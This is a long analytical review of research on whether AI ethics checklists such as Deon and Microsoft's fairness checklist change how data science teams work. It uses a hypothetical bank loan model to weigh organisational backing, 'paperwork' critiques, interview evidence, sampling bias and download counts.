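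For the doctoral dissertation *Beyond the Algorithm*, Malone-Gawu (2025) interviewed nine AI practitioners. They described having to justify fairness work against deadlines, budgets and performance metrics, and said that good intentions became diluted as projects went on. The sample is too small to show how widespread this is, but it does show that practitioners were still making the 2020 complaint five years later. Ruster's literature review, *Responsible AI Practices*, likewise lists "power to act" and organisational culture among four common barriers.

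*Beyond the principle-practice gap* (Do-Ngoc and Carmel, 2026) is the best recent challenge to the argument. It draws on interviews, held between October 2025 and February 2026, with 14 people who design or govern AI systems for fighting human trafficking. They worked in law enforcement, business, research and survivor support. Some ethical concerns shaped the systems, but people narrowed or postponed others, or never acted on them. Nearly everyone in this field is committed to the cause, so if bad incentives and indifferent managers were the whole problem, people should have acted on more of these concerns.

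Do-Ngoc and Carmel explain this by the interviewees' professions and institutions, which affect what each person recognises as an ethical problem. For example, some features of escort advertisements that developers use as signs of trafficking also appear in advertisements for consensual sex work. An investigator might see this as an accuracy problem that better data would solve, while someone who supports sex workers might see a tool that will send the police to people who have not been trafficked. People can enter in a checklist only the concerns they recognise, as in Smith's thermostat example, and a chief executive's full support changes that only if it also brings other people into the discussion.

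### What the list adds

If organisational backing accounts for much of a checklist's effect, the checklist itself may be unnecessary. A manager who wants the bank's team to compare error rates can tell the team to do it. Testing whether the checklist also matters would require comparing teams with and without one, and with and without someone who has the authority to delay a release. The interview studies cover only part of this comparison.

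| Checklist or template | Authority to hold up a release | What the studies found |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Chance discoveries and unpaid volunteers (Madaio and colleagues; Rakova and colleagues) |
| Yes | No | Staff mostly ignored the templates or filled them in afterwards (Nahar and colleagues) |
| Yes | Yes | A few interviewees welcomed assessments that led to committee approval (Ali and colleagues) |
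| No | Yes | No evidence from these studies |

The last row matters most here. If teams with authority but no checklist did just as well as teams with both, the checklist would add nothing. Unless the comparison includes such teams, it is hard to tell whether checklists work only with backing or whether backing alone produces the effect.

Supporters of checklists can reply that a list gives organisational backing a concrete form. One participant in the 2020 study recalled a chief technology officer saying that staff needed to think about ethics. "And that was magic," the participant said, because someone in authority had asked for it. The participant couldn't enforce anything in an organisation of a thousand people, but could write questions for teams to ask themselves and hope that leadership would get people to use them.

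The officer's instruction had authority behind it but didn't specify what anyone should do. At the bank, a similar instruction would leave the team arguing over whether Thursday's release could go ahead. A checklist item that requires a comparison of error rates before the ship review is much more useful, because the analyst knows which test to run, the product manager knows to leave time for it, and the reviewer knows what to ask for. If a manager emailed a list of what every team must do before release, that email would already be a short checklist.

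How much structure a checklist provides depends on its wording. Ali and colleagues report that when ethics workers introduced engineers to fairness toolkits, the engineers asked what score they had to reach, perhaps 80% or 85%, and often there was no clear answer. An executive quoted in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *The Three Obstacles Slowing Responsible AI* similarly complained that auditors have accepted principles for financial statements but none for fairness. A checklist without thresholds, such as Microsoft's, makes the chief technology officer's wish more definite but doesn't give engineers the target score they asked for.

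A checklist can also give people knowledge that organisational backing alone can't. One designer in the 2020 study thought that people wanted to do the right thing but didn't know what to ask.

Organisational backing does not always have to come first. One participant had worked on internationalisation, the adaptation of software to other languages and countries, before there was a checklist for it, when translated files broke the company's software every day. Over years, the people who dealt with the failures got the rest of the company to change how it wrote code. The researchers similarly hoped that asking teams to consult affected groups at every stage would help them push their organisations to change, although participants had said they lacked the resources to do so. By 2020, however, the researchers had not seen fairness practices spread upwards in this way. A broken build also gets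 attention much faster than a loan model that turns down the wrong people, because it disrupts the engineers' own work.

### The comparison with accessibility

The most encouraging precedent for participants was the accessibility review, which checks whether people with disabilities can use a product. One product manager said that the accessibility checklist had made the requirements very clear, and that it didn't matter if only one person was asking for the review. For a while, teams released products despite accessibility problems, but "now they definitely block shipping".

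This is one person's recollection, but it fits the argument well. The reviews had begun before teams were willing to stop a release for them, so something other than the reviews must have changed. Many participants credited leadership with making accessibility, security and privacy priorities, and believed fairness would need the same treatment. The checklist also helped, because a lone employee could point to a requirement instead of having to win an argument.

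Another participant recalled a less encouraging example from security, where people had ticked everything off a checklist and assumed that their products were safe, "And they were not good." Security already had the formal processes that participants wanted for fairness. A company can require every team to complete a checklist and still release products with faults that the checklist doesn't cover.

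Fairness is also harder to review than accessibility. The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, which many companies follow, include measurable requirements, such as a minimum contrast of 4.5 to 1 between ordinary text and its background. A reviewer can measure the contrast and refuse to approve a page that fails. The bank has no comparable standard for how large a gap in error rates between ethnic groups is too large, or for whether error rates are the right thing to compare. A fairness reviewer who wants to stop Thursday's release therefore has to defend a judgement to a product manager who has a deadline to meet.

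The fairness criteria that a team writes for Microsoft's checklist can partly address this problem. If the bank's team sets a limit on the gap in March and exceeds it in June, the reviewer can hold the team to its own limit. But a team that expects a reviewer to enforce the limit has a reason to set a loose one, so someone who isn't responsible for the release date would also need to approve the limit.

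## The case that checklists turn ethics into paperwork

Suppose the bank now fully backs its checklist. The checklist is compulsory, a reviewer can hold up a release, and a vice-president reads the results every quarter. The product manager therefore needs a completed ETHICS.md by Wednesday, and the quickest way to get one is to have the analyst write something that nobody will question. Critics fear that this kind of pressure leads teams to fill in more forms without acting more ethically.

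The word "paperwork" covers four complaints, and someone could accept one of them and reject the others:

- The form becomes the goal. The analyst works on getting the file accepted and stops thinking about the applicants.
- A finished form gives false assurance. Managers see 21 ticks and stop worrying about the model.
- Responsibility passes to people without power to act. The analyst's name is on the file, but the product manager sets the release date.
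- The organisation uses the form as public cover. The bank tells journalists and regulators about its checklist, whatever its teams do with it.

A researcher can watch a team fill in the form to see whether completing it has become the goal. The other complaints are harder to check, because false assurance depends on what the form's readers believe, blame may be assigned long after the release, and organisations seldom write down their motives.

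### When the form becomes the goal

A team knows when it has finished a form, but work on fairness has no such end point. A busy team can therefore drift, without anyone deciding to, from making the model fair to getting the form accepted.

Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?*, observed something close to this, though they studied software toolkits for measuring and reducing unfairness, not ethics checklists. In spring 2022 they gave 30 practitioners a dataset and a brief from an imaginary hospital that wanted to predict which patients would be readmitted within 30 days. The participants talked through their work aloud. Twenty of them already knew one of two toolkits, Fairlearn or IBM's AIF360, and had it available. The other ten did the task without a toolkit, took a tutorial on one, and then used it for a similar task. The researchers could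 compare how these ten worked before and after the tutorial, and compare them with the experienced users.

The toolkits helped the newcomers think about fairness. This had not come naturally to them on the first task, but on the second they discussed whether the model's outputs might be unfair and weighed measures of fairness against accuracy. However, six of the ten newcomers took the toolkit at face value. They ran every measure it offered without considering what each one meant, and declared the model satisfactory once certain numbers, often picked arbitrarily, looked acceptable. Four of the nine people with moderate experience of fairness work did the same, as did two of the 11 with the most.

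This is direct observation, but of unpaid volunteers working on an invented problem. The toolkit's effect is also hard to separate from the interviewer's, because the newcomers credited the discussion more than the toolkit. All the participants who had learned about fairness by talking to researchers or colleagues from other disciplines chose measures to suit the case. Balayn and colleagues concluded that training, personality and employers' incentives also shaped how people used the toolkits. In *Harmful Impacts of ML*, Balayn (2025) later found no standard across developers' concerns and practices, which is another reason not to blame the tools alone.

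The best evidence from a real workplace comes from a company that Nahar and colleagues observed in 2023, where data scientists ticked boxes with little thought. After several project meetings, the researchers asked one data scientist about possible concerns, who immediately replied that "there are no responsible AI concerns for this project".

But the claim that checklists turn ethics into paperwork implies that practitioners thought more about ethics before they had checklists. Most of the newcomers in the toolkit study went from giving fairness little thought to giving it some, though their thinking was often shallow. There is also no sign that the data scientists at Nahar's company were thinking hard about fairness before the templates arrived.

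### False assurance

People who rely on a completed form can't tell from it how well the work was done. The bank's analyst knows that she compared error rates once, on last year's data, and that the sample of one ethnic group was tiny, but the vice-president sees only a tick. Finishing the list may also reassure the analyst herself that she can move on.

In *Owning Ethics*, Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019) worry that companies which handle ethics through repeatable processes, such as checklists and software packages, will conclude that ethics "has been done". They call this the "illusion of completion". They interviewed 17 people who were responsible for ethics at large technology companies, or had made it a personal mission there, and also drew on their own fieldwork in the industry.

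Metcalf and colleagues support this argument mainly by analogy with the Challenger space shuttle disaster of 1986. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the communications between NASA's engineers and managers before the accident and found that they had developed and followed their risk procedures responsibly. But over time, those procedures allowed them to carry on as if nothing was wrong while evidence of a fault kept appearing. If Vaughan is right, a team can sincerely do everything on its list and still become used to a danger. Metcalf and colleagues add that NASA at least knew which losses it would not tolerate, whereas technology companies have no such formal boundary.

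The analogy shows how false assurance could arise, but not how often checklists cause it. One interviewee seems to have held the belief that worries the three authors. A senior management consultant told them that a company won't have a problem with its AI if it has curated its data, checked for fairness and mitigated bias. The other relevant testimony comes from a participant in the 2020 study of Microsoft's checklist, who recalled security teams that ticked everything off and wrongly assumed their products were safe.

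Managers who feel assured by a completed checklist will struggle to find out whether that assurance is justified. *The rise of checkbox AI ethics* (Kijewski, Ronchi and Vayena, 2024) examined 17 earlier reviews of tools, frameworks and checklists for ethical AI, about half of them focused on healthcare. One of these reviews found that most tools had no reported formal method of development, and that none came with an account of how its makers had ensured it was valid and reliable. Another found that fewer than a third directly addressed how to evaluate whether the tool had worked.

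Despite the word "checkbox" in their title, Kijewski and colleagues did not observe anyone filling in a checklist. A tool that has not been validated may still work.

An experimenter could test for false assurance by showing managers the same model with and without a completed checklist and comparing how much further testing they order. None of these researchers did so. False assurance is still a serious risk with a clear mechanism, but there is very little evidence about its size. Whether harms persist after a team answers sincerely is a separate question, because the team can be wrong even if its managers stay vigilant.

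### Responsibility without power

A checklist can shift responsibility from managers to the people who build a system if its designers expect those people to control what happens to it. Suppose an investigator opens a bank's ETHICS.md file after a scandal and finds an analyst's "yes" beside the fairness question. The product manager, who gave the analyst one afternoon to test for fairness, doesn't appear in the file.

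Wong, Madaio and Merrill (2022), in *Seeing Like a Toolkit*, found that designers often do expect this. They searched for AI ethics resources as a practitioner might, collected 57 candidates and analysed 27, including Deon. Technology companies had produced 16 of the 27. The term "toolkit" covered software, worksheets, cards and guides as well as checklists. They read the documents to learn who was supposed to do the ethics work and what it involved.

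The ethics work in the toolkits was mostly technical work for individual data scientists and engineers, even where the documentation described fairness as a social problem as well as a technical one. Many toolkit designers urged teams to involve the people a system affects, but gave little guidance on how to find them or how much influence they should have. One set of instructions recommended a "neutral" user researcher without explaining what would make one neutral. In its documentation for Deon, DrivenData described the audience as "developers that have influence over how data science gets done". Wong and colleagues doubt that many developers have such influence.

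Some toolkits encouraged employees to object but gave them no power to enforce their objections. The design company IDEO wrote in one set of cards that any team member should feel able to raise a "Pause flag" over a feature, but the cards offered no help to an employee whose manager ignored the flag. Only one of the 27 toolkits contained resources for workplace organising, which might give employees the power to make managers act.

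Wong and colleagues analyzed toolkit documents and did not observe anyone using the toolkits. They say explicitly that they aren't calling for people to abandon toolkits, and one of them, Michael Madaio, had helped design Microsoft's fairness checklist. They recommend that toolkit designers give more help with the social side of ethics work and treat ethics as something employees pursue together.

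Interviews support the view that developers lack power. Participants in the toolkit study told Balayn and colleagues that they could make harms visible, but whoever had requested the model decided whether to use it. Very few described a clear division of responsibility. Some thought developers were responsible because they knew the system best, while others named executives or an ethics committee. These accounts agree with what ethics workers told Ali and colleagues about product managers.

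The evidence that blame then falls on these people is much weaker. Metcalf and colleagues argue that when a company relies on its engineers' good judgement, it can blame any failure on an individual. They use M. C. Elish's term "liability sponges" for workers who could end up taking that blame. The argument is plausible, but none of these studies documents a company punishing someone over a box they had ticked, so the complaint about blame, unlike the one about power, is still a prediction. The bank could avoid much of the problem by requiring the product manager to sign the file.

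### Public cover

The accusation of ethics washing began with ethical guidelines. AI Myths' *Ethics guidelines will save us* traces it to the idea that technology companies use voluntary principles to dodge regulation. On this account, they are happy with voluntary principles, or with mild laws that don't seriously threaten profits, but oppose laws that would restrict or ban a technology. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who made the accusation famous, sat on the European Commission's expert group on AI. In 2020 that group published a checklist that developers could use to assess themselves.

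A checklist may shield an organization from scrutiny better than a set of principles does, because it looks like action. The bank can truthfully tell a regulator that every team completes 21 items before release, and the regulator would have to read the files to learn how good the answers are.

At ethics events in Silicon Valley, Metcalf and colleagues routinely heard people describe ethics as self-regulation that would stave off government intervention. One engineer told them that in some cases "the appearance of effort matters more than results", and an ethics consultant admitted that companies' displays of concern can look like ethics washing. Their testimony is more credible because they had little to gain by saying so. But these insiders were describing the industry in general, and the researchers did not trace a particular company's checklist from a press release to a team that ignored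 it.

Kijewski and colleagues also cite the research group AlgorithmWatch, which found practical means of enforcement in only ten of more than 160 sets of AI ethics guidelines. That could be because the guidelines were for show, or because many of the people who wrote them had no power to enforce anything.

Self-interest can also lead a company to use a checklist properly. Another of Metcalf's interviewees said that ethics never makes a company money but can save it a lot. A bank that fears bad press about its loan model has a reason to advertise its checklist, but it also has a reason to look for problems in the model before a journalist finds them.

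### Sincere staff and empty forms

Metcalf and colleagues say they have no reason to doubt that people in these companies want to do good, ethical work. Such intentions seem inconsistent with empty forms. An older theory from sociology explains this combination better than an assumption of bad faith does.

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that organisations have many formal structures that seem to have little to do with the daily work, such as departments, policies and procedures, because organisations need legitimacy as well as efficiency. An organisation is more likely to survive if it fits what the public, the courts and important clients think a proper organisation looks like, whether or not the structures improve its work. It therefore keeps the structures to retain support, but often doesn't enforce them strictly because that would make the work less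 efficient. Sociologists call the resulting gap between formal structure and daily work decoupling. Close inspection would expose the gap, so people rely instead on what Meyer and Rowan call "a logic of confidence and good faith".

The bank might hire an ethics officer because customers and regulators expect a procedure for AI ethics. The officer believes in the job and writes a good checklist, but the loan team's bonuses still depend on the launch date. The officer trusts the team to answer carefully, the team trusts the officer to take care of ethics, and the vice-president trusts them both. The completed forms could then contain nothing of substance, even though nobody has lied.

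If this is right, researchers should find committed ethics staff and perfunctory forms in the same firm. They should also find that teams complete the forms when an outsider wants to see them, and that few people check the answers.

The company that Nahar and colleagues studied fits the first two predictions well. They spent about 22 hours observing meetings and working sessions, and interviewed two members of the governance team and three data scientists. The governance team coached people and encouraged them to reflect on risks, while data scientists skipped sections of their templates or filled them in afterwards for clients.

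The third prediction doesn't fit this case well. The governance team followed up on progress, and the company brought in university researchers to help strengthen the process. It probably wouldn't have let outsiders observe the process if it were content with a formality.

The templates may instead have failed because they lacked backing, which is hard to distinguish from decoupling until management makes the forms compulsory. After that, the answers should begin to affect releases if the problem was a lack of backing, whereas decoupling should produce more completed forms but no change in releases. Completed compulsory checklists would be useful evidence because a reader can count the empty or contradictory answers.

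### What critics have not compared

Defenders of checklists can reply that critics have seldom compared a team that uses a checklist with a similar team that doesn't. Deng and colleagues reviewed 161 studies, of which 106 used interviews and only two used controlled experiments. Just three used contextual inquiry, in which researchers watch people at work and question them about it. Researchers can learn from interviews that people find a form pointless, but not what those people would have done without it. The toolkit study is a partial exception, in which newcomers did better with the tool than they had before using it.

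The lack of comparisons is just as much a problem for supporters, who also claim that checklists change something. But it does weaken the first complaint. Researchers have seen some teams make the form their goal, but there is no good evidence that those teams would have taken more care without one.

If a bank's staff would have done no other ethics work, filling in a checklist as a formality wastes an afternoon. It is worse than having no checklist only if it causes further harm, for instance by reassuring a manager who would otherwise have ordered a test, or by persuading a legislator that no law is needed. Critics who want organisations to drop their checklists therefore need evidence that checklists give false assurance or convince outsiders that no further action is needed, much more than they need another study showing that people fill them in without thinking.

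A second reply is that checklists could ask better questions. The analyst can tick "Have we tested model results for fairness" in a second. If the item were "Which groups did you compare, and how large was the largest gap?", she would have to run the test or invent a number, and many people who would tick a box carelessly would balk at making up a result. Aucouturier and Grinbaum (2025) defend a training checklist on similar grounds in *Adressing the Value of Checklists in AI Ethics Training*. They call it a structural tool that nudges users to select the most relevant concerns, which takes more thought than ticking every item. *Training Bioethics Professionals in AI Ethics* describes a three-hour session in which trainees, given a checklist in advance, carry out mock ethics reviews in groups and then discuss the results.

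Both are descriptions of a method by people who favour it, and neither has a comparison group. Open questions are probably harder to tick off carelessly, but an indifferent team can still skip them, as happened with the templates at Nahar's company.

One reply is that people inside a company can use even a rule with little substance. Metcalf and colleagues describe an ethics specialist at a global software company who turned the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, a document far removed from the company's daily work, into practical guidance for screening out problematic customers. Wong and colleagues similarly suggest that toolkits framed in terms of human rights or business risk can draw on processes and resources that a company already has.

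The bank's analyst could do the same. If the annual report states that the bank tests every model for fairness, she can point out that nobody has tested this one. The more the bank has boasted about its checklist, the harder it is for the product manager to dismiss her objection. A checklist that a company adopts to deflect criticism can therefore still constrain the company, so the charge of ethics washing, even where it is true, isn't enough to show that the checklist is useless.

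This works only if an insider knows the rule and is willing to quote it, and the interviews with ethics workers suggest that quoting it can have bad consequences for them. The rule must also be worded so that a team can clearly violate it, unlike Microsoft's instruction to "consider" aborting development.

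## How data science teams use checklists

Supporters and critics both make claims about what a team does once it has a checklist. Researchers have studied responsible AI work in companies since 2019, but few of their participants had used an ethics checklist, and the researchers rarely watched anyone use one.

### From hallway conversations to procedures

Deng and colleagues tried to find every peer-reviewed study of how people in industry do responsible AI work. They started with 45 papers they already knew and searched four computer science databases by keyword. In several other databases they read the first 300 results of each search, then followed citations in both directions until they found no new papers. Each paper had to involve practitioners directly, through methods such as interviews, surveys or workshops, so they left out papers that only presented a tool. When they stopped collecting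 in August 2025, they had 161 papers, including two from 2019 and 49 from 2024.

The older papers mostly describe work that depended on luck or one determined employee. Papers from 2023 onwards more often describe procedures, such as in-house routines for fairness testing, oversight committees, and databases of user complaints. Some companies now hire engineers specifically for responsible AI, and in some jobs good documentation counts towards an employee's performance targets. Deng and colleagues also cite research from 2024 in which organisations were turning voluntary guidelines into compulsory checklists and internal audits.

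Practice probably changed, but comparing old papers with new ones is a weak way to show it. Once companies employ responsible AI engineers, researchers can recruit them for studies, and these engineers will describe more procedures than ordinary developers would, even if ordinary developers still work as they did in 2019. In one study in the review, Vaast avoided this problem by interviewing the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. The practitioners thought people had come to treat AI ethics as more important. This is good evidence that attitudes changed, but it doesn't show what the practitioners' teams did differently.

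The evidence of a shift is weaker for checklists than Deng and colleagues suggest in their review. They write that practitioners in a 2024 study "actively customized checklist items" and built them into their work, in contrast to the 2020 research on Microsoft's list. But most participants in the 2024 study had never used an ethics checklist, and they customised one during the interview because the researchers asked them to.

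Formal procedures have not made responsible AI work a priority. More than 120 papers published from 2019 to 2025 report weak organisational support. They describe understaffed responsible AI teams that have to fit their tests into product developers' schedules, which often leaves time only for a superficial check. The problem is worse at startups, because even those that see the point of testing for bias are busy trying to survive. More than 120 papers also found that people assigned to responsible AI work lacked the training for it.

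These are counts of papers, and several papers may describe the same few large firms. Researchers who ask about obstacles will also hear about them. About 80% of the papers include participants from the United States, and only nine include anyone from Asia. Most of the papers concern conventional predictive models, so it is unclear how far the findings apply to teams that build generative AI.

The bigger weakness is that researchers seldom watched practitioners work. Interviews were by far the most common method, with 27 participants on average. An interviewee can say that her team has a checklist, but she may not know how carefully her colleagues fill it in or want to say how carefully she fills it in herself. Deng and colleagues want more researchers to spend long periods inside teams, but companies rarely allow it.

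### One team's use of Deon

*Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize* (Madaio, Chen and colleagues, 2024), the study that Deng and colleagues cite, is the most detailed research on how practitioners adapt an ethics checklist. Madaio, Chen and colleagues interviewed 13 practitioners from seven organisations, most of whom worked at large technology companies. In interviews of about an hour, they asked each person about a recent project and had them adapt Microsoft's fairness checklist to their own work while thinking aloud. Participants also drew storyboards of how their team had adapted or would adapt a checklist. The method is meant for work that takes too long to observe directly, so it relies on what people remember and choose to tell.

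Six of the 13 participants had used a checklist. Three had used Microsoft's, one had used Deon, and two had used sales and software architecture checklists unrelated to ethics. Of the four who had used an ethics checklist, three worked on health projects and one on predictions for the public sector. The participants who worked on social networks, text prediction and machine translation had not used one. With so few people, this difference could be chance, but health and government teams are used to forms and outside rules, so they may adopt checklists more easily.

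The Deon user managed data scientists at a consultancy and had worked on a machine learning model in healthcare. The manager's team started each project with a general list, "the bones of the checklist", and usually held a meeting about it, either as one session of a half-day kickoff or separately. The team used this meeting as a pause point, which Deon does not provide.

The team then added concerns specific to the field. The manager gave the example of a rule against sharing patient information protected by HIPAA, the US health privacy law. Deon's default list has general items on securing data and limiting exposure of personal information, but it doesn't mention HIPAA, so a team using only the default list could tick those items without checking what the law requires.

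The meeting helped again later in the project, when the team reached the question of whether the model included race or gender. Someone could point out that they had already discussed this and that the answer depended on the model's goal. In the manager's example, the team wanted to measure how an effect differed between groups, so it had to include those attributes. The manager called this a "shorthand" and thought it was one of the most valuable parts of the process.

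This is a good example of what DrivenData hoped for. Deon has no rule for choosing between limiting personal data and collecting data on race or gender, so the team worked out its own rule, which it could reuse without repeating the argument. The conversation also fits Shilton's definition of a values lever because it ended in agreement about how to build the model.

But the account comes from the person who ran the process, and the data scientists at those meetings might describe them differently. The manager did not mention the list revealing a problem nobody had thought of, or the team dropping a feature because of the list. A healthcare consultancy might well have discussed race and gender without the list. The account is decent evidence that a team can adopt Deon and talk it through, but weak evidence that doing so changes the system.

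Data scientists often don't make the final decision, so the manager saw the checklist as a "grassroots" tool for forcing the conversation on the people who do. If a compliance officer made every project complete it, the manager said, people would "just do it as busywork". The manager thought the checklist was useful to people who engaged in good faith, but didn't know how to get a whole company to do that. DrivenData likewise describes the checklist items as meant for discussion "among good-faith actors" on the page that hosts the code for its program, *deon*.

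### Owners, tasks and finished items

Most of the other participants in the study by Madaio and colleagues described how they would use a checklist, not how they had used one. They expected three kinds of difficulty, which some people who had used Microsoft's list had already encountered.

Nobody was clearly responsible for the checklist. Participants mostly thought that product, project or program managers should adapt it, because those managers already handled compliance. One product manager who had used Microsoft's checklist said that the manager would have to work out with the data scientists which parts applied. But a cloud architect who advised client companies called creating a template "a gray zone", and said that sometimes nobody developed it further because it had no clear owner.

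Deon fits this division of labour awkwardly. To change the default list for future projects, a team edits a configuration file and passes it to a command-line program. Madaio and colleagues point out that this takes technical knowledge that not everyone involved will have. A product manager can still edit the text file that Deon produces, but has to repeat the edits for every project.

Teams can also adapt a checklist badly. Madaio and colleagues recount a case from earlier research in which a team used a template to document one dataset, then reused its version for a second dataset that it believed to be similar. That version lacked sections that turned out to be highly relevant to the second dataset. The same could happen at the bank if the loan team borrowed ETHICS.md from colleagues who predict which customers will open a marketing email. Those colleagues might reasonably have deleted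 the item on explaining the model's decisions. The loan team needs that item because applicants will want to know why they were rejected, but the team could overlook it when using the shortened file.

Another difficulty was turning items into tasks. One policy adviser loved the question in Microsoft's list about whom the system will give power to or take power from, but expected colleagues to reply, "Well, what do I do about that?" If the model takes away applicants' chance to argue their case with a loan officer, the bank's team could act on the question by building an appeals process. But somebody first has to see that appeals are the issue, and the question alone may not be enough to show them.

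The adviser, who had not used a checklist before, also wanted to know which items a team must deal with immediately and which could wait. Participants often weren't sure who had the authority to set these priorities. Madaio and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that a team might start with harms to its largest or best-paying group of users, which could worsen existing inequalities.

Several participants wanted to put the items into the software their teams already used to plan and track work. This would make the items harder to forget, but such software is often designed for tasks that a team completes once. If the bank's team closes the fairness test in March and retrains the model in May, the task stays closed although the result is out of date. The policy adviser was inclined to add fairness questions to existing reviews, such as those for privacy, because people were tired of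 reviews. That could save time, but reviewers might treat fairness as a branch of privacy. A privacy reviewer may be glad if the bank deletes the ethnicity data that the analyst needs to compare error rates.

The last difficulty was deciding when an item was done. Several participants wondered whether somebody should approve completed items, but most felt that nobody on their team, or even in their organisation, knew enough about responsible AI to do it. The product manager who had used Microsoft's list wanted a trained adviser who could read the answers and say "you thought about this, but you didn't think about this". The manager also didn't know who would make the final decision to go ahead if a test found that the system worked worse for some groups. The University of Rochester Medical Center avoids part of this problem by naming the consultants a team must call. Microsoft's list doesn't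 do this, so each company has to find its own reviewer.

Madaio and colleagues see a benefit in this extra work, because a team that argues over which items to keep may become more alert to possible harms and learn to talk about them in the same terms. One data scientist who had used Microsoft's checklist valued it as a way "to sensitize people", and the Deon user's shorthand is an example of shared terms. The cloud architect went further and said that the main result of a checklist people really follow is awareness, not the completed template. But the architect's experience was with lists unrelated to ethics. If the benefit does come from arguing over the items, a company that gives its teams a finished list may lose much of that benefit, even if the list is perfectly tailored.

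### Templates under observation

The Deon user's account contrasts with what Nahar and colleagues saw at a technology company in 2023. They had gone there to help improve its templates, checklists and audits, but changed their plans after seeing how data scientists responded. They observed three governance team meetings, eight project meetings, and four working sessions between a governance team member and a data scientist.

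One organization had both a data scientist who skipped the fairness and validation sections of a design template and a team that filled in its templates afterwards for clients. The governance team there explained the purpose of the templates, took people through training materials and answered questions. Data scientists still did the minimum when managers directly asked them to take part.

Both organisations had a document and at least one person who believed in it. At the consultancy, that person managed the data scientists and could put the checklist on the agenda. At the technology company, the supporters belonged to a separate team and attended other teams' meetings as guests. This may explain much of the difference between the two organisations, which would fit the view that a checklist needs the support of someone with authority.

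The difference could also come from the methods. One manager described their own practice from memory, whereas Nahar and colleagues watched other people work. By spending time with the data scientists as well as the governance team, they learned that the data scientists mostly ignored the templates. If they had interviewed only the two members of the governance team, they would have heard about templates, training and patient coaching, and might have reported another company with mature procedures. A reviewer might then have counted the company as evidence of the shift from ad hoc to formal work.

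Nahar and colleagues guess that people dismissed the subject because news stories about unfair AI are mostly about race and gender. Data scientists whose projects involve neither may conclude that they have nothing to worry about, and overlook risks to privacy or safety. Coaching them to fill in a template better would not correct that belief.

An older set of interviews suggests a more charitable explanation. Barocas and Boyd (2017), in *Engaging the Ethics of Data Science in Practice*, found that data scientists make ethical judgements all the time without calling them that. They decide what to do about incomplete data, or which error rate they can defend, and see this as doing their job well. When asked directly about ethics, many said "this is not my area". One interviewee couldn't decide whether to "know" the gender of the people in his model. If he knew it, he could check the model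 for bias, but if he didn't, he could claim that gender had played no part. Without a checklist, he had arrived at much the same question that the Deon team faced.

The data scientist who told Nahar and colleagues that a project had no responsible AI concerns might therefore still have thought about which errors would hurt people. The researchers observed only meetings and working sessions, and they acknowledge that people may have discussed such things differently elsewhere. But this doesn't explain why the data scientist with the design template skipped validation as well as fairness, since validating a model is one of the everyday judgements that Barocas and Boyd describe. She may have validated the model without writing it down, but then her template would be a poor record of her work.

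This affects how anyone should study the bank's team. An analyst who says she has no ethical concerns may still have a good answer to "Which mistakes would bother you most?" If she does, a checklist worded in terms of error rates might draw more informative answers from her than one worded in terms of responsible AI.

### Who volunteers for a study

Nahar and colleagues distinguish champions from non-champions because they suspect the two groups respond differently to the same tool. Champions push for responsible AI out of conviction or because it is their job, and Microsoft uses "champion" as a role title. Non-champions face the same problems in their daily work but don't particularly want to lead on them. They are probably the majority of practitioners, so a checklist that only champions use will leave most systems unchanged.

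Champions are much more likely to take part in research. Madaio and colleagues recruited people who had already dealt with fairness problems, partly through message boards about AI fairness, and asked participants to pass the invitation on. People who aren't interested in the subject don't read those message boards and probably know fewer people who do.

To see how far this can distort a result, suppose a company has 200 practitioners, of whom 20 are champions. Ninety per cent of the champions fill in the company's checklist carefully, but only 10% of the others do. That makes 36 careful users, 18 from each group, or 18% of the practitioners. Now suppose ten champions and ten others, typical of their groups, volunteer for a study. Nine of the champions and one of the others will be careful users, so the researchers will find that 50% of participants use the checklist carefully. That is almost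 three times the true rate, even though every participant told the truth.

Even researchers who try to avoid recruiting enthusiasts find it hard. For a later experiment on whether stories of harm help people notice risks, Nahar and colleagues tried to do so by advertising a study of model evaluation in general. From the 291 responses, they removed people with a strong interest in responsible AI and submissions that looked careless or fraudulent. After talking to the 29 participants, they still classed five as champions.

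| Type of participant | Number |
|---|---|
| Already pushed for responsible AI | 5 |
| Followed responsible AI procedures because the employer enforced them | 7 |
| Knew little about it but were willing to learn | 9 |
| Said it was important but had done little about it | 6 |
| Openly dismissed it | 2 |

Only two people openly called the subject irrelevant or hype. The researchers suspect that some of the six who praised it but did little about it felt the same way but were too polite to say so. Even a sample built to include people who don't champion the subject may therefore contain too few of those who are hardest to reach.

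Volunteer samples full of champions probably exaggerate how willingly and carefully people use checklists, but they may also exaggerate how badly organisations behave. A champion's complaint about the checklist itself deserves more weight. The product manager who had used Microsoft's list and wanted every project to complete it didn't know who had the authority to stop a system after a bad test result, and a less interested manager is unlikely to know either.

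Companies also choose whether to take part in studies. The company that Nahar and colleagues observed wanted to spread responsible AI practices throughout the organisation and had invited outsiders to help. The templates should have had a better chance there than at a company picked at random, so their poor result is more worrying, although it comes from only one company.

### What downloads and badges show

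Deon appears to have no published evaluation, although DrivenData released it in 2018. The consultancy manager's account is the best direct evidence of how a team uses it. Anyone can see how often people download Deon or bookmark its code, but these counts are weak evidence of use.

In March 2025, Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software, listed 292 stars and 52 forks for Deon. A star is a bookmark on GitHub, the site that hosts the code, and a fork is a copy that someone has made, usually to change it. Another Ecosyste.ms page, *pypi.org "checklist" keyword*, from around spring 2024, lists 306 downloads in a month from PyPI, the main public library of Python programs.

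PyPI's maintainers distrust download counts, which the Python Packaging User Guide's *Analyzing PyPI package downloads* describes as "highly inaccurate". The usual installation program, for instance, keeps a copy of what it downloads, so a second installation on the same computer may not count. The counts can also be too high, because some organisations run mirrors, which are servers that automatically copy the library for their own users. According to PyPI Stats, a site that publishes the counts, mirrors may inflate the figures for less common packages, and Deon is one of these.

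Downloads from Conda, another library of software for data scientists, show signs of the same problem. The table combines download counts from Anaconda's *deon* (December 2025) with release dates from piwheels' *deon*.

| Version of Deon | Released | Time as the newest version | Downloads from Conda |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2.1 | February 2020 | About 5 months | 3,639 |
| 0.2.2 | July 2020 | About 5 months | 3,429 |
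| 0.3.0 | December 2020 | About 5 years | 3,912 |

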